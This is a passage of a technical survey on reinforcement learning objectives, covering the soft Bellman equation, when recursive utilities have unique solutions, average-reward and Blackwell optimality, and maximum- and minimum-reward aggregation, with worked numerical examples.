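Putting this V into Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] gives the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary, "hard" equation uses the largest Q in each state as V instead.

Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and η = 1. The softmax policy chooses them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, for an average value of 9.73. The entropy bonus adds 0.58, so the state is worth 10.31, more than either action. This violates independence, under which a lottery over the two actions is worth their probability-weighted average. Dropping the bonus is also awkward, because making the second action available then lowers the state's value from 10 to 9.73.

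Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying the independence axiom only when the environment or an external lottery determines what happens. The axiom does not apply when the agent selects an action, because an agent that can choose keeps the ability to do something else. On this account, the entropy bonus is the value of being able to choose.

The theory begins with base prospects, each a state paired with a deterministic policy, so all the randomness comes from the environment. Pitis applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency to these prospects to obtain the affine relation from 2019. But dynamic consistency here compares only deterministic plans, and a Kreps–Porteus agent with a curved h would also satisfy it. The condition seems to need extending to lotteries over plans to give an affine relation. Pitis does make one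 further assumption explicit, that the relation still holds when the agent will choose at random in the next state.

Four conditions then govern the choice itself. "IIA" stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives.

- Policy IIA: the ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values.
- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the state would lose without that action. The same function must apply to every set of actions.
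- Policy monotonicity: a better action has a higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

If there are at least three actions and the discount factors are below 1, an agent satisfies all these conditions if and only if, for some η > 0, it uses a softmax policy, the entropy bonus and the soft Bellman equation.

Policy IIA implies the softmax. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d. Comparing a with b and b with c must agree with comparing a with c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing solutions are exponentials. A common alternative, choosing the best action most of the time and otherwise a random one, violates policy IIA. If 10% of choices are random, the better of two actions is 19 times as likely as the other, but adding a third action that is better than both makes the original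 two equally likely.

Value IIA produces the bonus. Let f(p) be the value that a state loses when it loses an action of probability p. Removing action 2 and then action 3 must cost the same in total as removing them in the opposite order. Together with the softmax probabilities, this leaves only

f(p) = −(1/η) log(1 − p)

In the example with two actions, removing the action with value 9 lowers the state's value by −log(0.73) = 0.31, the difference between 10.31 and 10. Removing actions one at a time until only action 1 is left lowers the value by −(1/η) log π(1) in total, and adding this amount to Q(s, 1) gives the formula for V(s).

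### How much rests on Value IIA

Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption that does much of the work, and shows that, given the other conditions, one can replace it and value monotonicity with

∂V/∂Q(s, a) = π(a)

If an action that the agent chooses 27% of the time improves slightly, it seems natural that the state should gain 27% of the improvement. This holds only if the resulting shift in probabilities has no first-order effect on value, which is true when the agent's randomness is already optimal in some sense but not when it is just error. With η = 1 and a best action worth 10, improving a second action from 5 to 8 lowers the plain average from 9.97 to 9.76, because the agent now chooses the worse action more often. Value IIA therefore comes close to assuming that randomness in choice has value. Pitis concedes that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable, and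 that they replace the question of why to use softmax with the question of why to accept these two forms of IIA.

Near-duplicate actions give a reason to reject both forms. Suppose a language model can choose among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability and the one distinct response 9%. Duplicates also inflate the value of a state. If a state has one action worth 10 and the designer adds an exact copy, the state's value rises to 10.69 at η = 1, and the agent would give up reward to reach a state with a duplicate action. Pitis recommends grouping similar actions and applying IIA within each group. When the actions are genuinely distinct, IIA has a practical advantage, since designers can add or remove actions without changing the relative probabilities of the rest.

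The axioms do not determine η either. Multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing η by ten leaves the policy unchanged, so a value of η is meaningful only relative to the reward scale. For a fixed reward scale and discount factors below 1, Pitis shows that the agent's actual return, excluding the bonus, never falls as η rises.

Discount factors above 1 cause a further problem, because a softmax policy gives every action some probability. Consider a single state with a safe action (R = 10, Γ = 0.5) and a risky one (R = −25, Γ = 2). An agent that always plays safe gets 20, while one that takes a single risky step before returning to safety gets −25 + 2 · 20 = 15. The hard Bellman equation therefore has a solution at 20. For η below about 0.38, the soft equation has no finite solution, because the policy takes the risky action, which doubles the value of the future, often enough for the value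 to grow without limit. Horizon continuity excludes this example, since repeating the risky action would double the weight of the future at every step. Pitis proves that the soft equation has exactly one solution for every η when horizon continuity and the technical condition from 2019 hold.

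## When the recursion has one solution, several or none

A recursion defines today's value in terms of tomorrow's, but there may be no values that satisfy it. For a discounted sum, we can check by adding up the rewards. We can't do this for most other aggregators because, as Peng and Guo point out, recursive utility generally has no explicit formula and is defined only as the solution of its own equation. If that equation has no solution, the aggregator defines no utility, and if it has several, the aggregator doesn't determine which one the agent should maximise.

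### Why discounting gives exactly one solution

An agent that receives 1 at every step and discounts with γ = 0.9 has a value V that satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. We can also find V by starting with a guess of 0 and repeatedly substituting the latest guess into the right-hand side, which gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. Each round multiplies the distance to 10 by 0.9, so it takes 66 rounds to come within 0.01. With γ = 0.99 the solution is 100, and the same accuracy takes 917 rounds.

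This procedure is value iteration. In an MDP it updates all states at once with the Bellman operator T, which replaces a guess v by

(Tv)(s) = max over a of r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]

The mathematician David Blackwell gave two conditions that together make such an operator a contraction on bounded functions:

- **Monotonicity.** If v ≤ w in every state, then Tv ≤ Tw in every state.
- **Discounting.** For some γ below 1, adding a constant c ≥ 0 to every value raises Tv by at most γc.

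Let c be the largest gap between two guesses v and w, so that v ≤ w + c everywhere. Monotonicity gives Tv ≤ T(w + c), and discounting gives T(w + c) ≤ Tw + γc. Exchanging v and w gives the reverse bound, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γc. If v and w are both solutions, T leaves them unchanged, so c ≤ γc, which forces c = 0. A solution exists because the changes between successive guesses shrink geometrically, so the guesses converge.

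The argument also gives an error bound for deciding when to stop. If the last round changed no value by more than d, every value is within γd/(1 − γ) of the solution. In the example, the step from 1 to 1.9 gives a bound of 8.1, which equals the remaining distance to the solution.

The ordinary Bellman operator meets both conditions. So does the risk-sensitive form of the earlier section on uncertainty, because its certainty equivalent is translation-invariant.

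The restriction to bounded guesses matters even when γ is below 1. If the value can depend on the date, V_t = 10 + k/0.9^t satisfies V_t = 1 + 0.9V_{t+1} for every k. All these solutions except k = 0 grow or fall without limit, and only the boundedness restriction rules them out. When rewards grow, economists measure the gap between guesses relative to that growth. Becker and Boyd describe such weighted distances as having a discount factor built in. For rewards that grow by 5% per step, the argument then works if 1.05γ < 1, which is also the condition for tail robustness.

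### Loops without discounting

Without discounting, a state that leads back to itself is enough to cause trouble.

| Loop | Equation | Solutions | Value iteration from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, γ = 0.9 | V = 1 + 0.9V | 10 | approaches 10 |
| Reward 0, γ = 1 | V = V | every number | stays at 0 |
| Reward 1, γ = 1 | V = 1 + V | none | grows without limit |
| Reward 1, maximum | V = max(1, V) | every number from 1 up | stops at 1 |

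The operators in the last three rows are monotone, but adding c to a guess can raise the result by the full c, so discounting fails. With the discounted maximum that Tang and colleagues use, the last equation becomes V = max(1, γV), whose only solution is V = 1.

A wrong solution can also produce bad behaviour. Suppose an agent can stop and collect 5, or wait one step for no reward, with γ = 1. The equation is V = max(5, V), and V = 7 solves it. An agent that believes this value prefers waiting to stopping at every step, so it waits forever and never collects anything.

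### Several solutions mean several utilities

In *Do Not Blame Bellman: It Is Koopmans' Fault*, Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024) argue that multiple solutions come from the aggregator, not the Bellman equation. They replace the contraction argument with Tarski's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, a monotone operator that maps everything between a lower and an upper bound back into that range has a least and a greatest fixed point. Under the paper's continuity conditions, iterating up from the lower bound finds the least fixed point, and iterating down from the upper bound finds the greatest.

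In one of their examples, an agent has an amount x of some good, consumes z of it and keeps the rest. The aggregator is min{x, δz + v(x − z)}, with δ between 0 and 1. One solution of the Bellman equation is v(x) = δx, under which any amount of consumption is optimal. Another is v(x) = x, under which the agent should consume nothing. The ambiguity is already present in the value of a fixed policy. If the agent never consumes, the value U must satisfy U = min{x, U}, which is true of every number up to x.

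They prove in general that if every fixed policy has exactly one value, the decision problem does too. To sketch the proof, let v̄ be the greatest solution, g a policy that attains it, and v any other solution. Following g for one step and then receiving v is worth at most v, because v is the value of taking the best action and then receiving v. Repeating this gives a falling sequence that ends at a value of g. But g has only one value, v̄, so v̄ ≤ v. Since v̄ is the greatest solution, the two are equal.

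When several solutions remain, Bloise and colleagues recommend the greatest. It always comes with an optimal policy that applies the same rule at every step, and the least solution may not. They give an example with one state, values between −1 and 1, and three actions with these aggregators (v⁺ and v⁻ are the positive and negative parts of v):

- **a:** √v⁺ − √v⁻
- **b:** √(v + 1) − 1
- **c:** −1/5 + v/3

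The least solution of the Bellman equation is 0. Under the least utility that fits each aggregator, choosing a or b forever is worth −1 and choosing c forever is worth −0.3, so no single repeated action comes near 0. The agent can get arbitrarily close to 0 by choosing b for enough steps and then c forever. One step of b gives a value of −0.163, two steps give −0.085 and three give −0.044. The greatest solution is 1, and choosing a forever attains it.

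In another of their examples, the aggregator is z + min{v(x − z), 1 + v(x − z)/2}. Under the least solution, v(x) = x, never consuming looks like one of the optimal choices, though the least utility of never consuming is 0. The greatest solution, 2 + x, correctly makes it optimal to consume everything at once, but it also assigns a utility of 2 to an agent that has nothing to consume, now or later.

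Bloise and colleagues give their advice on the condition that every utility that fits the aggregator is a legitimate objective. The maximum does not meet that condition. For a loop in which every reward is 1, the recursion is V = max(1, V). Its least solution is 1, which is the largest reward in the stream, but its greatest solution is whatever upper bound the modeler set. Dimitri Bertsekas, who works on dynamic programming, removes the ambiguity by fixing the iteration's starting guess. For the maximum of non-negative rewards, starting from 0 gives the right answer.

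Bloise and colleagues also give a test for uniqueness that is weaker than Blackwell's discounting condition. It allows discount factors above 1 in some states, as long as the spectral radius is below 1. Suppose two states alternate, each with a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 1.2 in one and 0.7 in the other. One step can widen the gap between two guesses at the values by 20%, but two steps always multiply it by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. The spectral radius is this long-run factor per step, √0.84 ≈ 0.92, so the equations V₁ = 1 + 1.2V₂ and V₂ = 1 + 0.7V₁ have one solution, V₁ = 13.75 and V₂ = 10.625. The test fits Pitis's requirement that discounting hold in the long run.

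### When Epstein–Zin utility exists

Epstein–Zin utility fails Blackwell's discounting condition. With β = 0.9, an EIS of 2 and constant consumption of 1, the recursion is

V = (0.1 + 0.9√V)²

Raising the guess from 0 to 0.0001 raises the right-hand side from 0.01 to 0.0119, an increase about 19 times as large as the change in the guess. The curve is concave and its slope falls towards 0.81, so it still crosses the diagonal only once, at the solution V = 1.

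Borovička and Stachurski (2017), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, build on this kind of argument. Consumption that grows by a fixed factor g shows what can go wrong. The value is then proportional to consumption, V = wC, and the recursion becomes

w^ρ = (1 − β) + βg^ρ w^ρ

With β = 0.98 and an EIS of 2, ρ is ½. Consumption growth of 3% per step then gives βg^ρ ≈ 0.995 and w ≈ 13.7. At 5% growth, βg^ρ ≈ 1.004 and no finite w solves the equation. With an EIS below 1, ρ is negative, and a solution can fail to exist when consumption falls. At an EIS of ½, for example, there is no positive solution if consumption shrinks by 3% per step.

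For risky consumption, Borovička and Stachurski replace g by a risk-adjusted long-run growth factor M. They take the certainty equivalent of total growth over n steps, C_n/C₀, raise it to the power 1/n and let n grow. If the state that drives growth stays within a compact set, which includes every model with finitely many states, then one solution exists exactly when

Λ = βM^ρ < 1

If the condition does not hold, the recursion has no solution. If it does hold, value iteration converges from any positive starting guess, and convergence from even one guess proves that the condition holds.

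M can be computed from a matrix K whose entry for a move from state x to state y is the probability of the move times the expected value of growth^α. K^n sums the products of these entries over all paths of length n, and it grows like r(K)^n, where the spectral radius r(K) is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of K. Hence M = r(K)^(1/α).

Borovička and Stachurski apply this to an economy that switches between average growth of 0.7% and 0.13% per period. With an RRA of 10, r(K) is 0.956 and M is 1.005. With β = 0.998 and an EIS of 1.5, Λ is about 0.9997, so a solution exists. (They print 0.99567, which is the value for β = 0.994.) With β = 0.999 and an EIS of 1.97, Λ is 1.0015, so no solution exists. Parameters this close to the boundary are common in asset pricing, where modelers discount the future very little so that distant risks matter.

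M depends only on long-run growth. If consumption fluctuates independently around a fixed trend, risk aversion has no effect on whether a solution exists. In the switching economy, existence also doesn't depend on whether the agent observes the current growth regime or has to infer it. Earlier conditions required growth to be bounded along every possible path, which excluded many models that have solutions.

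These results take consumption as given. Stachurski and Zhang treat an agent that chooses its actions and whose discount factor β varies with an outside state. They raise all values to the power α, which gives an equivalent but simpler problem, and obtain an exact condition for finitely many states. If a new independent draw sets β at each step, the condition is

(E[β^θ])^(1/θ) < 1, with θ = α/ρ

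In general, the condition uses the long-run growth of products of β^θ, which is again a spectral radius, instead of the expectation. If the condition holds, the Bellman equation has one solution and an optimal policy exists. Otherwise, policies do not have well-defined values and cannot be optimised.

The average discount factor does not by itself determine whether a solution exists. Suppose β is 0.9 or 1.05 with equal probability, so that its average is 0.975, and the RRA is 10. If the EIS is ½, θ is 9 and the left-hand side is 0.997, so the problem has a solution. If the EIS is ⅔, θ is 18 and the left-hand side is 1.014, so it has none.

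Unbounded states are harder to handle. *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness* (2020) extends the theory to them but, like earlier work, proves existence without uniqueness for some parameter values.

### Total and average reward

An undiscounted sum of rewards works if every policy is certain to reach an end. For example, a constant chance of ending at each step has the same effect as a discount factor. But some tasks, such as running a power grid, have no natural end and no reason to favour early rewards. In an endless task, the undiscounted sum usually diverges.

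An alternative is the average reward per step as the horizon grows. This average stays finite when rewards are bounded, but it may not converge. If a stream alternates between blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s, each twice as long as the last, the running average swings between ⅔ and ⅓ forever. In a finite MDP, the average converges under any policy that depends only on the current state.

A worse problem is that no finite stretch of rewards affects the average, which is why Koopmans' sensitivity postulate rules it out. A thousand rewards of −100 followed by 1s forever have an average of 1, the same as a stream of 1s from the start. This also makes the recursion useless. The average of a stream equals the average of what follows the first reward, so the aggregator is W(r, v) = v and the equation reduces to V = V.

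Differential values restore a usable recursion. They measure how much more reward an agent collects from a state than the average g would give it:

g + h(s) = max over a of r(s, a) + E[h(s′)]

The equation V = 1 + V had no solution for the loop, but g + h = 1 + h gives g = 1. In a slightly larger example, state A gives a reward of 0 and leads to B, and B gives a reward of 4 and leads back to A. The equations are g + h(A) = h(B) and g + h(B) = 4 + h(A). Solving them gives g = 2 and h(B) − h(A) = 2, so starting in B is worth 2 more than starting in A. The equations remain true if the same constant is added to both differential values, but an agent can still choose actions because it only needs the differences.

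Value iteration can still fail to converge. If we subtract g at each round and start from (0, 0), the guesses for A and B alternate forever between (−2, 2) and (0, 0). A common remedy is to make the process lazy, so that it stays in its current state with probability ½ at each step. The guesses then go from (0, 0) to (−2, 2) and stay there. The difference between the two values is now 4 instead of 2, but the best policy and the average reward are the same as before.

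### Learning average-reward policies

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities must estimate these values from samples. Q-learning does this for the discounted sum by moving each estimate Q(s, a) a little towards an observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Its theory relies on the contraction. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) explains that for the average reward, the operator never widens the gap between two guesses but need not narrow it, and its solutions are never unique. The method studied in the paper, relative value iteration, subtracts a reference quantity, such as the estimate for one chosen state and action, to keep the estimates from drifting.

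Researchers have known since 2001 that this method converges under suitable conditions, but guarantees on its speed were weak. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving ε^{-2} Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, list results from 2024 in which the number of samples needed for an accuracy of ε grows as ε⁻⁹ or ε⁻⁶, so halving the error takes 512 or 64 times as many samples. Kar and colleagues consider the ε⁻⁶ rate too optimistic for relative value iteration, where the sampling noise depends on the current estimates, and put the exponent near −10.

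Chen and colleagues reduce the exponent to 2, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. They assume that every policy can reach one particular state from anywhere, and they make the process lazy. Even then, one step may not reduce the usual measure of error, which is the largest value minus the smallest. They therefore construct another measure for each MDP, which takes several future steps into account and shrinks at every step. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) reaches the same exponent for agents that choose among options, which are courses of action lasting several steps.

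Kar and colleagues do not need a contraction. They assume only that an agent can travel between any two states under some policy, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good. They prove that the distance from a guess to the nearest exact solution is at most a constant K times the amount by which the guess fails to satisfy the equation. The expected loss of the learned policy then falls as 1/n after n rounds. This rate is possible because deterministic policies in a finite MDP have a smallest nonzero loss Δ, so any such policy that loses less than Δ is optimal.

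However, the constants in the error bound are enormous. The bound grows with K⁶, where K is at least (1 + 3D)(1 + 1/Δ) and D is roughly the longest expected travel time between states. With D = 10 and Δ = 0.1, K⁶ is at least about 1.6 × 10¹⁵. The result therefore can't be used to predict how long training takes, although it does establish how the error shrinks in the long run.

A related method, differential temporal-difference learning, estimates the average reward alongside the differential values. Earlier convergence proofs tied the learning rate to the number of visits to each state, but practitioners don't set it that way. Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, prove convergence with ordinary decreasing learning rates when the agent learns about the policy it is following. They need further conditions when it learns about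 a different policy.

Differential methods remain difficult to combine with neural networks. They use the prediction error to update the average-reward estimate, which then enters the next prediction error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) compares two ways of computing the prediction error in the video game Breakout and traces additional instability to this feedback.

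### Discount factors close to 1

Blackwell proposed a criterion that keeps discounting but removes the need to choose a discount factor γ. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1.

Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of 1 at every step, or lose 50 now and receive 2 at every later step. The second option is better when γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 51, which means γ above 51/52 ≈ 0.981. The Blackwell optimal policy is to choose the second option. An agent trained with γ = 0.95 would choose the first, although the second doubles its long-run average reward.

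A finite MDP always has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. The discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either identical or cross only finitely many times. Their order no longer changes after the last crossing. With infinitely many states, such a policy may not exist. In Lattimore and Hutter's example of a reward that grows while the agent waits, an agent with γ = 0.9 collects at the third step and one with γ = 0.99 at the ninth or tenth. The best time to collect keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for all high discount factors.

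Blackwell optimality is stricter than maximising the average. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value of a policy in a finite MDP has the form

g/(1 − γ) + h + terms that vanish

where h is the differential value, also called the bias. The streams (3, 2, 2, …) and (0, 2, 2, …) both have an average of 2, but their biases are 1 and −2, so the first reward counts after all. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) describes the resulting ladder, due to the operations researcher Arthur Veinott. Its lowest rung compares averages, the next uses the bias to break ties, and further rungs use the vanishing terms. A policy that is optimal on every rung is Blackwell optimal.

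One could compute a Blackwell optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with γ above the threshold, but the threshold may be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, cite examples with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a million for 60 states. The running time of standard methods grows with 1/(1 − γ). Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding Blackwell optimal policies.

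Learning adds another obstacle. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe two policies with long-run averages of 2 and 2 + θ, where the agent has to estimate θ from noisy rewards. The first policy has better early rewards, so it is the better choice if θ is exactly 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. No finite amount of data can show that θ is exactly 0. Their algorithm's probability of recommending a wrong policy still tends to zero, because it treats nearly equal averages as equal until there is enough data to tell them apart. It can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equations for both average and bias, even when the agent only needs the best average.

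*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the criterion to language models, using it to define the shortest reasoning among the most accurate policies. If one policy succeeds 90% of the time after 100 tokens and another succeeds 80% of the time after 10, the more accurate one has the higher discounted return only when γ is above about 0.9987.

### Equal treatment of all steps

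The average treats all steps equally but doesn't change when a single reward does, while a discounted sum responds to every reward but favours early ones. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) showed that no continuous ranking can both treat all steps equally and rank a stream higher whenever any of its rewards is raised. This result holds when two streams count as close if their rewards are close over a long enough opening stretch.

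To see why, let X be the stream with reward 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. By equal treatment, moving the 1 to step 10, step 1,000 or any later step gives a stream as good as X. As the 1 moves later, these streams approach the stream of zeros, so by continuity the stream of zeros is at least as good as X. This contradicts improvement, which implies that X is better than the stream of zeros.

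This proof fails if closeness depends on the largest gap at any step, because each of these streams then stays at a distance of 1 from the zeros. But in 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed, without assuming continuity or any definition of closeness, that no function that assigns a number to every stream can satisfy both equal treatment and improvement.

The contradiction arises because the streams' values would require more non-overlapping intervals than the number line can hold. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number x between 0 and 1, let X(x) pay 1 at step t if q_t < x and 0 otherwise. Let Y(x) be the same stream with one of its zeros raised to 1. Y(x) is better than X(x), so there is an interval between their values. For a larger number x′, the stream X(x′) has infinitely many 1s that X(x) lacks. Under equal treatment,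 moving the extra 1 in Y(x) to one of those steps does not change its value, so Y(x) is worse than X(x′). The intervals for x and x′ therefore do not overlap. Every real number between 0 and 1 would then have its own interval containing a different rational number, which is impossible because the rationals are countable and the reals between 0 and 1 are not.

The overtaking criterion, proposed by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, ranks streams without assigning them numbers. It ranks X at least as high as Y if, from some step onward, X's running total never falls below Y's. Bowling and colleagues compare policies similarly. The criterion satisfies equal treatment and improvement, but it leaves pairs with oscillating totals unranked. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no numerical function preserves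 this ranking, whatever the definition of closeness. An aggregator takes a numerical value for the rest of a stream as an input, so it cannot use this ranking.

For the streams that fixed deterministic policies produce in a deterministic finite MDP, comparing averages first and biases second satisfies both requirements. Exchanging two rewards changes neither number, and raising one reward once raises the bias. The agent has to keep both numbers and compare them in order, because no single number can replace them when both can vary freely. Blackwell optimality also breaks the remaining ties in favour of earlier rewards. It ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …) because 1 is greater than γ for every γ below 1, so it remains slightly impatient however close γ comes to 1.

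## Maximum, minimum and average reward in place of the sum

The conflict between equal treatment and a numerical value arises only for reward streams that never end. Many tasks do end, such as a search for a drug molecule, a spacecraft landing or a year of trading. In these, a designer can score an episode by its best reward, its worst reward or its mean, and Tang and colleagues give a general method for computing such scores one step at a time. Computing a score this way is easy, but choosing actions by it is harder, and several papers on maximum reward got that step wrong.

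### Running statistics

The recipe works backwards from the last reward. It has four parts: a set of running statistics, their initial value at the end of the episode, an update rule that incorporates one reward at a time, and a read-out that turns the statistics into a score.

| Rule | Statistics | Initial value | Update with reward r | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted maximum | m | −∞ | max(r, γm) | m |
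| Discounted minimum | m | ∞ | min(r, γm) | m |
| Mean | n, s | 0, 0 | n + 1, s + r | s/n |
| Variance | n, s, q | 0, 0, 0 | n + 1, s + r, q + r² | q/n − (s/n)² |

Here n is the number of rewards, s is their sum and q is the sum of their squares. For the stream (1, 1, 3), updating from the last reward to the first takes (n, s) from (0, 0) to (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 5), so the mean is 5/3. Over the same steps q goes from 0 to 9, 10 and 11, so the variance is 11/3 − 25/9 = 8/9. Other read-outs give the range or the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides the mean return by its standard deviation. The recipe does not cover the median, because no fixed number of running statistics determines it exactly.

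The initial value of ∞ keeps the end of an episode from lowering the minimum, as an endless run of zeros would.

With a discount factor below 1, the updates for the maximum and minimum are contractions, so Tang and colleagues can prove that each has only one solution. But discounting changes what these rules measure. At γ = 0.9, a single reward of 5 has a discounted minimum of 5, while three rewards of 5 have a discounted minimum of 4.05. The longer stream gets a lower value although its smallest reward is the same. For the mean and variance, the updates shift two sets of statistics by the same amount without bringing them closer together, so the uniqueness proof does not apply. This does not matter in an episode that is certain to end, because the backward calculation gives a single answer.

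### Why the update must preserve order

A recursive formula lets a Bellman equation evaluate a given policy, but finding the best policy also requires that if one future is better than another, it is still at least as good after the update combines each with the same earlier reward. Otherwise the agent may discard the future that is best for the whole reward stream.

Each row of this table compares two futures, first alone and then after an earlier reward.

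| Rule | Futures compared | Alone | After an earlier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 or 5 | 3 < 5 | after 10: both 10 |
| Mean | (5) or (4, 4) | 5 > 4 | after 0: 2.5 < 2.67 |
| Variance, lower is better | (1, 1) or (3, 5) | 0 < 1 | after 4: 2 > 0.67 |
| Expected minimum | even gamble on 10 or 1, or a sure 2 | 5.5 > 2 | after 2: 1.5 < 2 |

The maximum and the minimum satisfy only a weak form of stationarity, in which an earlier reward can make two futures tie but can never reverse their order. Working backwards therefore still finds a best plan under either rule when outcomes don't depend on chance. Because of the ties, other plans can be equally good when judged from the start but worse when judged from a later step.

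Adding the same reward to two streams can reverse their ranking by mean, because a new reward moves the mean of a short stream more than that of a long one. Adding a 0 lowers the mean of (5) by half, to 2.5, but that of (4, 4) by only a third, to 8/3. This reversal cannot happen if every episode has the same length, because the mean then ranks streams exactly as the sum does. The ranking by variance can reverse even when lengths are equal, as the third row shows, where (1, 1) has zero variance until a 4 comes before it.

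Tang and colleagues state a Bellman optimality equation for any ranking of the statistics, without requiring that order be preserved. The theorem is correct, but it concerns a policy that is best from every state at once, and such a policy may not exist. Suppose an agent that maximizes average reward receives 0 and then chooses between (5) and (4, 4). The best plan is (4, 4) when judged from the start but (5) when judged from the moment of choice, so no policy that depends only on the current state can be best from both.

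When their Q-learning algorithm updates the first step, it includes the reward of 0 in each future's mean before picking the better future, so it assigns the start a value of 2.67. When the agent reaches the choice, it compares the futures without the 0, takes the 5 and ends up with a mean of 2.5. It therefore does not carry out the plan whose value it learned. An agent that stored the count and sum of its past rewards in its state could follow that plan.

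### The expected minimum

When rewards are random, preferences can reverse even for the minimum. In the last row of the table, the gamble is better than a sure 2 when nothing comes before it. After a first reward of 2, an outcome of 10 leaves the minimum at 2, but an outcome of 1 lowers it to 1. The gamble then has an expected minimum of ½·2 + ½·1 = 1.5, so the sure 2 is better. The right choice depends on a reward the agent has already received, which an expected value computed from the current state alone leaves out.

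It is tempting to put the expected value of the future into the formula for the minimum:

V = min(r, E[V′])

After a first reward of 2, the formula gives min(2, 5.5) = 2 for the gamble and min(2, 2) = 2 for the sure payment. The agent is indifferent between them, although the gamble has a 50% chance of a lower minimum. By Jensen's inequality, the formula never gives less than the expected minimum, and the matching formula for the maximum never gives more than the expected maximum.

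So the formula defines a different objective. It has the Kreps–Porteus form h(r, E[V′]), except that h is only weakly increasing. Because the minimum is concave in the future value, the agent prefers to learn the outcome late. If it learned the result of the gamble before the first reward, the formula would give 1.5 instead of 2, so the agent would give up some reward to learn the result later. With the maximum, which is convex, the agent would prefer to learn it early.

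Tang and colleagues recognise the difference and consider both objectives valid, depending on the application. They describe the alternative as aggregating expected rewards, which is not quite accurate for V = max(r, E[V′]), because this also differs from the maximum of the expected rewards. Suppose the first reward is 0, and a coin then decides whether the next two rewards are (12, 0) or (0, 12). The expected rewards are 0, 6 and 6, so their maximum is 6. The recursion gives 12, because each branch is worth 12 after the coin toss. Their view that either objective can be useful is also doubtful for the minimum. A designer who chooses the minimum for safety usually wants to avoid bad outcomes, but the recursion averages over outcomes, so a good one can offset a bad one.

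### The same error in maximum-reward learning

In 2006, Kian Hong Quah and Chai Quek proposed learning from the maximum reward and tried it on a problem of choosing when to stop. Their method replaced the sum in Q-learning with a maximum, and their derivation swapped the order of the maximum and the expectation.

Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to design drug molecules. A program that builds a molecule through a series of reactions needs only one very good product, which can appear at any step. Their derivation starts from the expected maximum, but its second line moves the expectation over everything after the next state inside the maximum, which is correct only if nothing after the next state is random. The operator they then define also moves the expectation over the next state inside the maximum, while their learning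 rule takes the maximum for each observed transition and then averages. When outcomes are random, the intended objective, the operator and the learning rule can therefore give three different values.

They correctly prove that their operator is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point. The proof does not show that this fixed point is the expected maximum.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example where the error changes the decision. An agent first receives a reward of 6. One policy then leads to 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the other to 9 or 7.

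| Policy | Expected maximum of both rewards | max(6, expected second reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 0 | ½·12 + ½·6 = 9 | max(6, 6) = 6 |
| 9 or 7 | ½·9 + ½·7 = 8 | max(6, 8) = 8 |

The riskier policy is better because the 6 protects the agent from the 0. The recursion ignores this protection and picks the other policy.

Later papers describe the 2020 paper's contribution differently. Veviurko and colleagues credit it with correcting the exchange of expectation and maximum, but add that its method still gives wrong values in random environments. They fix this by including the largest reward so far in the state. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, write that the 2020 paper rediscovered the 2006 algorithm. This second account fits the derivation better.

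### What maximum-reward training achieves

The error does no harm in a deterministic environment, and Gottipati and colleagues first tested their method in one. Their agent has 11 steps to collect gold on a small grid. The top route gives a total of 26.8 and includes a mine worth 9. The bottom route gives a total of 27.5, but its best mine is worth 6. In ten runs of each method, ordinary Q-learning always took the bottom route and the maximum version always took the top one, so each method found the best route for its objective.

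For drug design, they changed the target in an existing method, PGFS, from a sum to a maximum. The best scores over 400,000 training steps rose slightly, from 7.89 to 7.97, 7.55 to 7.67 and 9.05 to 9.20 on predicted activity against three HIV targets, and from 27.22 to 27.60 on a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. They report an improvement on all five rewards, but on the fifth, a general index of drug-likeness, both methods reached 0.948, as did random search and the starting compounds. The best discount factor also differed between rewards, so some of the gains may come from tuning.

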